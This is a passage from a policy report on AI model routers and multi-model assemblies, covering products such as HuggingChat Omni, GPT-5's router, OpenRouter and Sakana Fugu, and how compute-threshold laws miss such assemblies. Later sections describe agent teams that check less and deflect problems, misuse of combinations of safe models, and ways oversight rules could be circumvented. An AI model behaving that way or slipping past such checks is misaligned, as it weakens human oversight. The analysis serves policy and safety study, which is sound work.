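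| OpenRouter (founded 2023) | A startup that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August 2026 | More than 400 models, open and closed |
| Sakana Fugu (June 2026) | Sakana AI | Leading closed models from several companies |

### HuggingChat Omni

Of the public systems, Omni comes closest to combining only open models. Hugging Face, whose website hosts open models, launched it as the new version of its free chat service. The Decoder's *Hugging Face launches Omni Chat, an AI router for open source models* lists DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the model families Omni can call.

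Omni works from a list of routes. Each route has a name, a written description of the requests it covers, a primary model, and fallback models in case the primary one is unavailable. A member of the HuggingChat team, victor, in *[NEW] HuggingChat Omni*, gave these examples:

| Request | Route | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Help choosing between two job offers | Decision support | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Code for an image carousel on a web page | Code generation | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion weights |
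| A mystery story set in a lighthouse | Creative writing | Kimi K2 |
| A sentence to translate into French | Translation | Command A Translate |

Arch-Router, a router from the company Katanemo, is a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It receives the conversation and the full list of routes, and it writes the name of the route that fits best. In an example from Katanemo's *Arch-Router-1.5B*, there are five programming routes, and a user pastes in an error message from a Python module. The router outputs only "bug_fixing". Ordinary software then looks up which model handles that route.

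Tran, Paracha and colleagues (2025), in *Arch-Router*, write this as two functions, one inside the other:

model = *T*(*F*(*q*, *C*))

Here *q* is the conversation, *C* the list of written routes, *F* the router and *T* the table that assigns a model to each route. Operators can try a new model by changing one entry in *T* or create a new route by adding a sentence to *C*, and neither change requires retraining. The Avengers' lookup table is similar, but its entries come from test results. In Omni, a person decides which model is best for each kind of work, and the router has no information about how good any model is.

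Tran and colleagues trained the router on about 43,000 examples. Language models wrote the routes and conversations, and the researchers made the examples harder by adding off-topic messages, misleading routes and sudden changes of subject. On four public sets of conversations, Arch-Router chose the right route for 96.1% of messages, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (96.2%). It chose correctly for every message in 88.5% of conversations, compared with 87.5% for Claude, and was more than 28 times as fast. Before training, the Qwen model it was built from chose correctly for 34.4% of messages.

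These figures measure whether the router matched a request to the right description, not whether the user got a good answer. Tran and colleagues point out that the choice between routes is arbitrary when their descriptions overlap, as when a question about a non-disclosure agreement fits both "review contract clauses" and "analyze legal documents". They also note that even perfect routing leads to a poor answer if the operator has assigned a poor model to the route. Victor's launch post does not compare Omni's answers with those of a single model, so it is unclear whether Omni does better than sending every request to DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2.

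Omni's router runs on every message, so several models can take part in one conversation, but only one answers each message. Omni does not split tasks or merge answers, so a single model would have to handle both halves of the earlier question about the new compound. This works tolerably well because nearly all the models it routes to are general-purpose. Hugging Face also hosts models for biology, chemistry and time series, but Omni has no component to turn a chat message into the input those models need.

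### What users can host themselves

The chat software is open source, and anyone can run a copy by supplying a database, an access key and the address of a service that runs the models. They can also write their own routes in a text file. The router is small enough for an ordinary laptop, at about 3 gigabytes with two bytes per weight. The worker models make the whole system hard to run locally, since Qwen3-Coder alone would take about 960 gigabytes at the same precision.

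Hugging Face doesn't run all of Omni's workers itself. Omni passes requests to outside hosting companies, and victor told users that their privacy depends on which of these companies they allow in their settings. Some users thought this was much worse than the old service, and one called it unacceptable. People who host the chat software themselves control the routes and stored conversations, but their requests still go to a hosting company unless they also run the models on their own machines.

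According to the same discussion, Victor had paid 65 cents for 1,840 requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, about a thirtieth of a cent each. Even so, the most common complaint was that the free allowance ran out within hours and did not renew the next day. Several people asked for a setting to favour cheap models. The Decoder reports that Omni picks the fastest, cheapest or most suitable model, but the routes Victor describes depend only on the type of task.

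### GPT-5's router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI Academy promised in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that they would no longer need to pick the "right" model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that quickly chooses between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on signals including when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often the answers are correct.

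Smaller versions of both models take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* therefore lists four models behind the chat window, all of them general-purpose. The router mainly decides how much computing to use on a question, rather than which specialist model should answer it.

The launch of GPT-5 went badly. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many people had assumed GPT-5 was one model. They disliked having less control and missed the older models it replaced, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested that the router might be sending parts of the same query to different models, which would explain small contradictions in the answers, but he could not confirm this. OpenAI fixed faults in the routing, raised usage limits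 and brought back GPT-4o for paying users. It also let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*), although Altman expected most to stay with Auto.

The router changed which models people used. According to figures Altman published soon after the launch, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Many people who would never have opened the menu were getting a stronger model for their harder questions.

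That was expensive for OpenAI, and many users disliked waiting for reasoning models, which can take minutes to reply. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. On December 11, 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and those on the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI said these users preferred the ordinary chat. They could still choose a reasoning model by hand, and Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

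OpenAI had also used the router as a safeguard, sending conversations in which someone showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which handled them better. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it began sending these conversations to the fast model in October 2025, after an update made that model equally good at them. The December change ended this special routing for free and Go users. OpenAI cited the newer fast model's better scores on safety tests as justification.

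By late October 2026, ChatGPT again largely let users choose how much thinking to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider for this. One model, GPT-6 Sol, handles the four levels from Instant to Extra High, while GPT-6 Astra powers the most expensive level. Only the Business plan has a setting for adding extra thinking automatically. OpenAI had planned from the start to merge the fast and reasoning models into one, and it has now mostly done so. Some work is again divided within the top tier, where GPT-6 Pro can assign different parts of a task to several agents, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

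The AI researcher Aiden Chaoyang He, whom Goldman interviewed, had predicted something like this in 2025. He expected companies to alternate between routing among specialised models and consolidating them into one, depending on costs and business pressure. Other interviewees gave reasons why routing might last. Robert Nishihara of the software company Anyscale argued that a developer can upgrade one part of a routed system without retraining the rest, and You pointed out that a company can keep using older models for questions whose answers don't change. You's belief that single models were close to their limits has turned out to be wrong.

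### OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to more than 400 models from over 80 providers through a single integration. Developers can choose a model themselves or let the service pick one. Stripe says automatic selection depends on task complexity, price, speed and reliability. OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend on models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026).

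Stripe announced in August 2026 that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter. Neither company disclosed the price. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* puts it at more than $8 billion, the *New York Times* reported $7.5 billion, and Bloomberg's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026) reported more than $7 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion three months earlier.

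In March 2026 OpenRouter's revenue was running at about $50 million a year. If nearly all of that came from its 5% fee, customers were spending about $1 billion a year through the service. The $8 billion Stripe agreed to pay is 160 times the annual revenue. Stripe is probably not paying that much for skill at choosing models, since OpenRouter's automatic router did much worse than GPT-5 alone in LLMRouterBench. Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) suggests that routing could become a commodity, and that the deal lets OpenRouter concentrate on customer relationships instead of its margin on each request. Free competitors already exist. Branscombe's *As demand for model routing intensifies, Agent Router is the open-source alternative* (2026) describes one that grew out of an existing open-source gateway. Meta is reportedly building its own router, which it may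 use to cut its AI costs.

Axios reports that the five most popular models on OpenRouter are all open. OpenAI and Google each have one model in the top ten, and Anthropic has none.

This ranking probably overstates the role of open models in the wider market. Companies that mostly use one closed model can buy it directly from its developer, while people who want to compare prices have more reason to use a marketplace. If the ranking counts tokens, it also favours cheap models. At late-2026 prices, equal spending buys four times as many tokens from the open Kimi K3.1 Pro as from the closed GPT-6.2 Astra.

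The ranking is good evidence that many developers find open models adequate for a large volume of work, but it doesn't show how many assemblies people have built. A developer who sends every request to one cheap open model adds as much to its total as one whose controller divides work among ten.

### Sakana Fugu

Sakana AI's Fugu accepts requests as if it were a single model and passes them to a pool of other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. Plain Fugu builds on Trinity, picks one model for each input and is meant for everyday use. Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor and takes longer because it writes plans of up to five steps for several models.

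Plain Fugu keeps Trinity's small selecting layer but drops the roles, so the chosen model always acts as a worker. Sakana AI first trained it on questions with known answers. Every worker tried each question several times, and its average score *r* determined how strongly the selector should favour it:

*p*(*j*) = exp(*rⱼ*/*τ*) / Σ exp(*rₖ*/*τ*)

Here *p*(*j*) is the target probability of choosing worker *j*, and *τ* sets how sharply the formula separates good workers from bad ones. Suppose two workers solve a question in 80% of attempts and a third in 40%. With *τ* = 0.2, the targets are about 47%, 47% and 6%. If the target were a single winner, the choice between the two equal workers would be arbitrary.

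The second stage used an evolutionary search, as Trinity's training did, but on whole coding-assistant sessions, which involve editing files, running programs and reacting to errors. Some models are good at proposing a plan but poor at using tools, and a single question does not reveal this. Fugu chooses a model again at each turn of a session. On a test of command-line work, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, often switching to Opus at difficult points in debugging.

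Fugu-Ultra's workers can act on the user's files, which caused a problem that the Conductor did not have. When later workers could see everything the first one had done, they tended to follow the same path and added little. Sakana AI therefore hides each worker's actions from the others within a plan, except for the results that the plan passes on. Workers do see the full record of earlier requests in the same conversation, so they don't have to search for the same files again.

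The scores below compare both versions with whichever of the three named workers did best on each test.

| Test | Best worker | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 69.2 (Opus) | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 78.2 (GPT) | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 88.5 (Gemini) | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder contests) | 88.4 (GPT) | 87.8 | 90.8 |
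| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8 (Opus) | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 84.2 (Opus) | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.3 (Gemini) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.9 (Gemini) | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 (Opus and GPT) | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 74.3 (GPT) | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCRv2 (details in long texts) | 94.8 (GPT) | 86.6 | 93.6 |
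| Average | 72.8 | 71.9 | 74.4 |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best worker on seven tests, tied on one and lost on three. Its average is about four points higher than that of GPT-5.5, the best single worker overall, which averages 70.5. Using the best worker for each test would give more than half of that lead. The remaining 1.5 points match the Conductor's margin over the best worker for each test.

Plain Fugu scored slightly below such a table, mostly because of two tests. On SWE-Bench Pro it scored 59.0, ten points behind Opus, which it could have called every time. That score is very close to GPT-5.5's 58.6, which suggests that the selector often chose the wrong worker. However, the workers' scores mostly come from their developers, and Fugu ran with a deliberately minimal set of tools, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

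Fugu-Ultra had a smaller advantage on longer work. In one of Sakana AI's own experiments, each system spent about 14 hours trying to improve the training of a small language model, with 123 attempts per run and three runs per system. Fugu-Ultra's average final loss was 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collects mixed opinions from early users. The researcher Ethan Mollick called Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow" after his usual coding tests took 30 minutes. Another user used up a five-hour allowance on one request. Several people found Fugu good at reviewing code. In one test, it built a simple game in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the tester preferred Opus's game.

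### The claim about export controls

Sakana AI advertises Fugu as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The slogan refers to American export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which had recently cut off some users. Sakana AI argues that a country or company that depends on one supplier can suddenly lose access, while Fugu can replace any model in its pool that becomes unavailable. Sakana AI compares Fugu-Ultra's scores with those of Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which was in Fugu-Ultra's pool.

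The Decoder objects that Fugu still depends on the models in its pool, including proprietary ones such as Claude Opus. If several leading suppliers restricted access at once, Fugu would have few models left to call. It may make a customer more resilient, but it does not give them sovereignty.

The objection is strong because the three named workers all come from American companies, and one government could restrict them together. Losing Opus 4.8 alone would lower the best worker score on SWE-Bench Pro by almost 11 points, to GPT-5.5's 58.6. Fugu does protect customers against a dispute with one supplier, but protection against a broad export ban would require open models, whose weights customers could already have on their own machines. At launch, Sakana AI listed open models only as planned additions.

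### Why people adopt routers

Cost is the best-documented reason for using routers. Axios attributes the growth in routing to worries about AI bills, and reports that prices have fallen sharply since mid-May 2026 as the leading companies tried to win back customers. Routers can also raise costs when they pick expensive models, as OpenAI found with its free users.

Choice of supplier matters mostly to businesses, which want to change models without rewriting their software. Some also don't want to share their internal knowledge with an AI company. Omni and plain Fugu therefore let customers exclude particular hosts or models. Sakana AI's main selling point is access. Omni provides access in a different sense, by letting people try open models that are far too large for their own computers.

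Extra capability is a less common reason to use a router. Of the four products, only Fugu is sold mainly on outperforming every model in its pool, and it beats them by a few points. GPT-5's router gave free users more of an ability OpenAI already had, while OpenRouter mostly gives developers a wider choice of models and prices. None of the four is known to use a single-task scientific model as a worker.

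This is weak evidence about what would happen under a strict tier. Businesses have little reason today to assemble narrow models, because they can rent a good general one for a few dollars per million tokens. They would have much more reason to try if they could not get general models on acceptable terms. They could then build on parts that already exist: the common connection to hundreds of models, the automatic fallbacks, the editable list of routes and a small downloadable router.

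## Applying single-model thresholds to assemblies

Most laws on powerful AI apply to one model at a time, or to the company that trained it. Someone who connects existing models may therefore have few duties, even if the combined system can do far more than any of them alone. Most of these laws set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because a developer can estimate that number early and it has tended to rise with a model's ability.

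### The EU's two lines

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Since August 2025, companies that offer such models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip part of the documentation.

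That definition contains no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft had proposed 10²² (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025).

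A model can pass the numerical test and still be narrow. A speech transcriber may exceed 10²³ operations and produce text, but the European Commission does not count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Its other examples of narrow models include those that play chess or model the weather. A strict tier would leave much the same models open. The tuned medical and legal models are general-purpose by this test because they write text and keep most of their base models' abilities.

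Some weak general models fall below the Commission's compute threshold. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per weight per training token. FlexOlmo's public model has 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²² operations. FlexOlmo's seven experts were each trained on a twentieth as many tokens, so the total for the joined model is probably below 6 × 10²². The joined model answers questions in many fields, but the Commission would not normally presume that it is general-purpose.

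The second threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). According to the same note, a distilled or compressed model's training compute includes that of the original. The EU therefore already counts some training done on another model, but only when one model is derived from the other.

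### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. It covers broadly trained models whose training, including the developer's later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opposition and dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill.

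New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a similar one in Illinois and describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

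In these states, the duties apply to companies that train a model above the threshold, so they don't apply to a company that only connects other companies' models, however capable the combination is.

### A bill that covers systems

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do it. Developers would also have to stop work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new federal department has set rules.

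Because the bill concerns systems, an assembly could fall under it even if none of its parts did. A router in front of hundreds of superhuman narrow tools might meet the first definition, although Aguirre's scheme would let people train each tool without permission. It is less clear whether the 10²⁵ figure covers the combined training of a system's parts, because "a system trained on 10²⁵ operations" could refer to either the total or the largest part.

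The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists traits including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one such trait. The ban on possession could apply to a person who downloads open models and connects them at home.

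An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, went further by including systems that people can "easily" modify to reach human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, a developer might be responsible for a component that becomes dangerous only once someone connects it to other components.

The bill is broad enough to cover assemblies, but it also covers much else. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that one precursor trait is the capacity to automate AI research, and that the sponsors say today's models can do this. By the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the leading models in use now. Casar, who is enthusiastic about medical uses, says the bill would not pause all AI.

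| Law | Trigger | Unit | Does it add up separate parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Wide range of tasks, usually above 10²³ operations | Model | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Model | Only earlier versions of the same model |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Model and developer | No |
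| New York's RAISE Act | The same figures | Model and developer | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Human-beating performance, a precursor trait, or 10²⁵ operations for the pause | System | Unclear for compute, yes for abilities |

### Ten specialists under the line

Ten specialist language models, each trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would individually be at 30% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Their combined training compute would be 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold, but each model would still face only the basic duties for general-purpose models, or none if it were truly narrow. The total is also well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California and New York use. Exceeding that would take 34 such models. Under Aguirre's proposal to count every network that contributes to an output, the ten models would exceed the reporting threshold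 but remain far below the cap.

Adding up the parts is harder than it looks, because specialists often share a base model. Suppose all ten began as copies of a general model that took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and each received another 10²³ in its own field. Every specialist still has a history of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a simple sum again gives 3 × 10²⁵. But the training that actually took place was

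2.9 × 10²⁴ + 10 × 10²³ = 3.9 × 10²⁴

Counting the base once gives a total below the EU threshold and about an eighth of the simple sum. It also makes more sense, since ten copies of the same general training don't contain ten times the knowledge. A regulator would need to know which base each model came from, and developers of open models don't always publish that.

The same ten experts can also fall above or below the threshold depending on how their operator packages them. If the operator fuses them into one mixture-of-experts, as FlexOlmo does, the result is one model, and its training compute would presumably include all of theirs. If the operator keeps them as separate files behind a router, the Act treats them as ten models. The threshold does not depend on which system performs better.

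### Who would be responsible

Suppose three companies trained the ten specialists and published the weights, and a small business downloads them and connects them with a router. Under EU rules, each of the three companies is responsible for its own models. The small business could become the provider of a model by substantially modifying it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Connecting models takes no training, so the small business does not meet this test.

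Even companies that tune specialists usually wouldn't exceed a third of the base model's training compute. For the shared base model in the example, a third is about 9.7 × 10²³ operations, and each specialist's extra training took only 10²³. A company that can't be expected to know the base model's training compute instead compares its own training with a third of 10²³, or with a third of 10²⁵ if the base model poses systemic risk. The same tuning would exceed the lower of these thresholds, so a company that knows less about its base model could end up with more duties.

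The fourth party may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, which is the Act's term for a finished product. Those duties depend mainly on how the product is used. If the business sells the assembly to employers to sort job applications, it has to meet the rules for high-risk uses. If it offers a general chat assistant, it mostly has to make clear that users are talking to a machine. It would not have to run the tests for dangerous abilities that the systemic-risk rules require.

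The Commission might be able to cover some assemblies by designating the controller as a model with systemic risk, because the Act's criteria for designation include the tools a model can access. ToolOrchestra's controller calls other language models as tools, so a planning controller like this might count as a model with very powerful tools. That reading is untested, and it wouldn't work for a lookup table or for Trinity's tiny selecting layer, which are not general-purpose models. It also makes little sense for assemblies run by home users, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach across the EU market.

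Under California's law, this assembly would not create duties for any of the four parties. Tomašev and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "problem of many hands". When many agents each contribute a small part of an outcome, it is hard to trace who is accountable, and having one central overseer may not be possible.

### What compute no longer measures

Training compute has become a weaker guide even to a single model's ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Read literally, the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York would miss most of these models, although Anthropic has duties if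 any of its models crosses it. The EU's lower threshold may still cover them.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator that relies on outside estimates could therefore put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

The total also does not reflect the effect of an assembly's controller, because the controller can change performance a great deal while adding almost nothing to the compute. The Conductor's seven workers, for example, scored far higher when the trained Conductor wrote their plans than when GPT-5 did, although the workers' training compute was the same in both cases.

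LawAI, a research group on law and AI, recommends compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models a policy should cover, with capability evaluations as a promising complement. Such a filter works poorly for assemblies because it screens each specialist separately, and no later step tests them together.

### Testing a model with tools

Besides asking a strong model questions, laboratories and outside evaluators usually test it in a scaffold, a program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its commands on a computer and returns the results. When testing for dangerous abilities, they often switch off the model's refusals, and they try different prompts and several attempts per task to avoid underestimating what it can do.

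METR, a nonprofit evaluator, expresses the results as a time horizon. It collects software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do them, and has the model attempt each one repeatedly. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. With *h* at two hours and *k* at 1, the model would succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks.

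These evaluators test models with tools and scaffolds, because these can raise scores considerably. But the tools are usually a command line, a browser or a search engine, and any extra agents are usually copies of the same model. No laboratory or public evaluator appears to have published a dangerous-capability test of an assembly built from other developers' models. Sakana AI's published scores for Fugu, the closest commercial case, measure performance on tasks such as coding, science and customer service.

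*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that testing models one at a time is inadequate, because people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone.

Testing every combination is impractical. Twenty open models can form 21,679 different pools of two to five models, and adding one more model creates 6,195 new ones, before counting different controllers. But many of these pools would perform alike, since later additions to a pool improved performance little in LLMRouterBench. An evaluator could therefore maintain a few reference assemblies made of the strongest open models and a good open controller. Before a developer published a new model, the evaluator would add it to each reference assembly and measure the change in performance. This wouldn't find every dangerous combination, but it would test the new model with models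 it is likely to be combined with.

### Teams that act less safely

A system-level test would also have to examine how the system behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team.

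This matters for assemblies because a worker model often receives only a brief. Earlier experiments found that handoffs lose information, which may include the reason a request is risky. A planning controller receives the whole request, so it is the natural component to lead on safety. But the rewards used to train ToolOrchestra's controller, Trinity and the Conductor do not include safe behavior.

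A company that sells an assembly can give its controller this job and keep it there, but someone who builds one from downloaded models can omit the job, just as they could omit the safety expert in Morrison and colleagues' modular model.

### Recognising collective capability

Tomašev and colleagues, who warn that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of agents, also propose ways to detect it. The main sign they propose is a group of agents that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups can do, the rate at which new collaborations produce new abilities, and signs that the network is consolidating around a stable core of agents that exchange a lot of information.

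The main sign is hard to measure because a few failures don't prove that a model can't do a task. A worker with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. An evaluator needs 29 straight failures to be 95% confident that the chance is below 10%. Testing ten workers this way takes 290 runs per task, or 29,000 for 100 tasks. Each worker also needs the same tools and as much computation as the assembly, because much of the apparent benefit of teams in earlier comparisons came from extra tries.

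This sign would also miss the simplest way of building a broad assistant. A router passes on one worker's reply, so every task it solves is one that some worker can solve alone. Suppose ten specialists each reach a passing score in one field out of ten:

| System | Fields passed | Tasks solved that no worker can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Any one specialist | 1 | 0 |
| The ten behind a perfect router | 10 | 0 |

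The router adds nothing on the collective measure, yet it gives a user ten fields instead of one. Measuring an assembly therefore requires a second measure, which is the number of fields the assembly passes minus the number its broadest worker passes. In this example it is nine. For a pool of general models it would usually be close to zero, because the broadest worker already passes in nearly every field. The second measure also takes much less testing, because one set of ordinary tests per field is enough. A planning controller could score on both measures.

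Evaluators could use METR's time horizon to track the hardest tasks, measuring it for each worker and for the assembly in several fields, not just software. The rate of new abilities takes more care to measure, since an assembly may improve because a worker improved. Testing each new controller with an unchanged set of workers would distinguish the controller's gains from the workers'. It would also reveal any sudden jump from better orchestration, which Tomašev and colleagues worry about.

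To detect a stable core, an evaluator could record how much text each pair of agents exchanges and check whether the same small group handles a growing share month after month. A marketplace or a large hosting company could collect such records, but nobody can collect them from assemblies running on private computers. Tomašev and colleagues accept that collective ability may grow gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, and suggest tracking its growth rate as well as setting thresholds. Human participants complicate the measurement further. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that sets its own goals and hires human experts for narrow tasks as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

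### Where a rule could act

A rule could apply to the component models, to the controller or to the service that runs the models:

| Point of control | What a rule could require | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Tests before anyone publishes the weights, including tests inside a reference assembly | Nobody can recall a published model when later releases make it more useful to misuse |
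| Controller | Tests of the whole assembly, records of its work and a safety lead | Controllers are cheap to make and easy to replace |
| Hosting service | Checks on customers, monitoring and cutting off abuse | Small models run without a host, and each host may see only part of a task |

A rule on components has the widest reach, because it applies before anyone downloads the model. It also has to be right the first time, because developers can't undo a release. Whoever assesses the model would have to predict which other models will exist in a few years, and a cautious regulator could keep a harmless tool closed because of what others might connect to it. Leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data is more robust, though another model in the pool may still cover it.

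The controller turns separate models into an assistant, but a rule on controllers would be easy to get around. The main training run for COLLATOR's controller took about 25 hours on one machine, the Avengers' controller is a table of scores, and any general model can do the job with written instructions. Licensing glue models, the modest connecting models that one proposal would leave open, would not stop people from using such substitutes. The rule would work much better for companies that sell assemblies, because they can be identified and have customers and something to lose. It could make them responsible for testing the combined product, which would fill the gap in the four-party example.

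Hosting services can still keep records and refuse customers after a model's release. Most people who use the largest open models depend on a host, because these models need far more memory than a home computer has. But HuggingChat Omni sends requests to several hosting companies, and a company that receives only one step of a plan can't judge the whole plan. Sharing records between hosts would help, but it would also create a detailed log of what millions of people ask. If hosts were required to share records, customers could move to hosts in countries without the rule.

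Tomašev and colleagues recommend combining safeguards in four layers: the design of the market in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Their market would be insulated from the open internet. Data would pass through approved gateways, and there would be human checks before agents affect the real world. The layers protect well if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Three safeguards that each miss 20% of abuses would together miss 0.8% if they failed independently.

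For open assemblies, the failures are closely linked, because a person who runs everything on a private computer avoids both the hosting service and the insulated market, and can also choose the controller. Only the decision to publish each component still affects what that person can do. Ordinary home hardware can run models of up to about 7 billion weights, so a rule on components would have to cover small specialist models that hold dangerous knowledge, which compute thresholds are least likely to catch.
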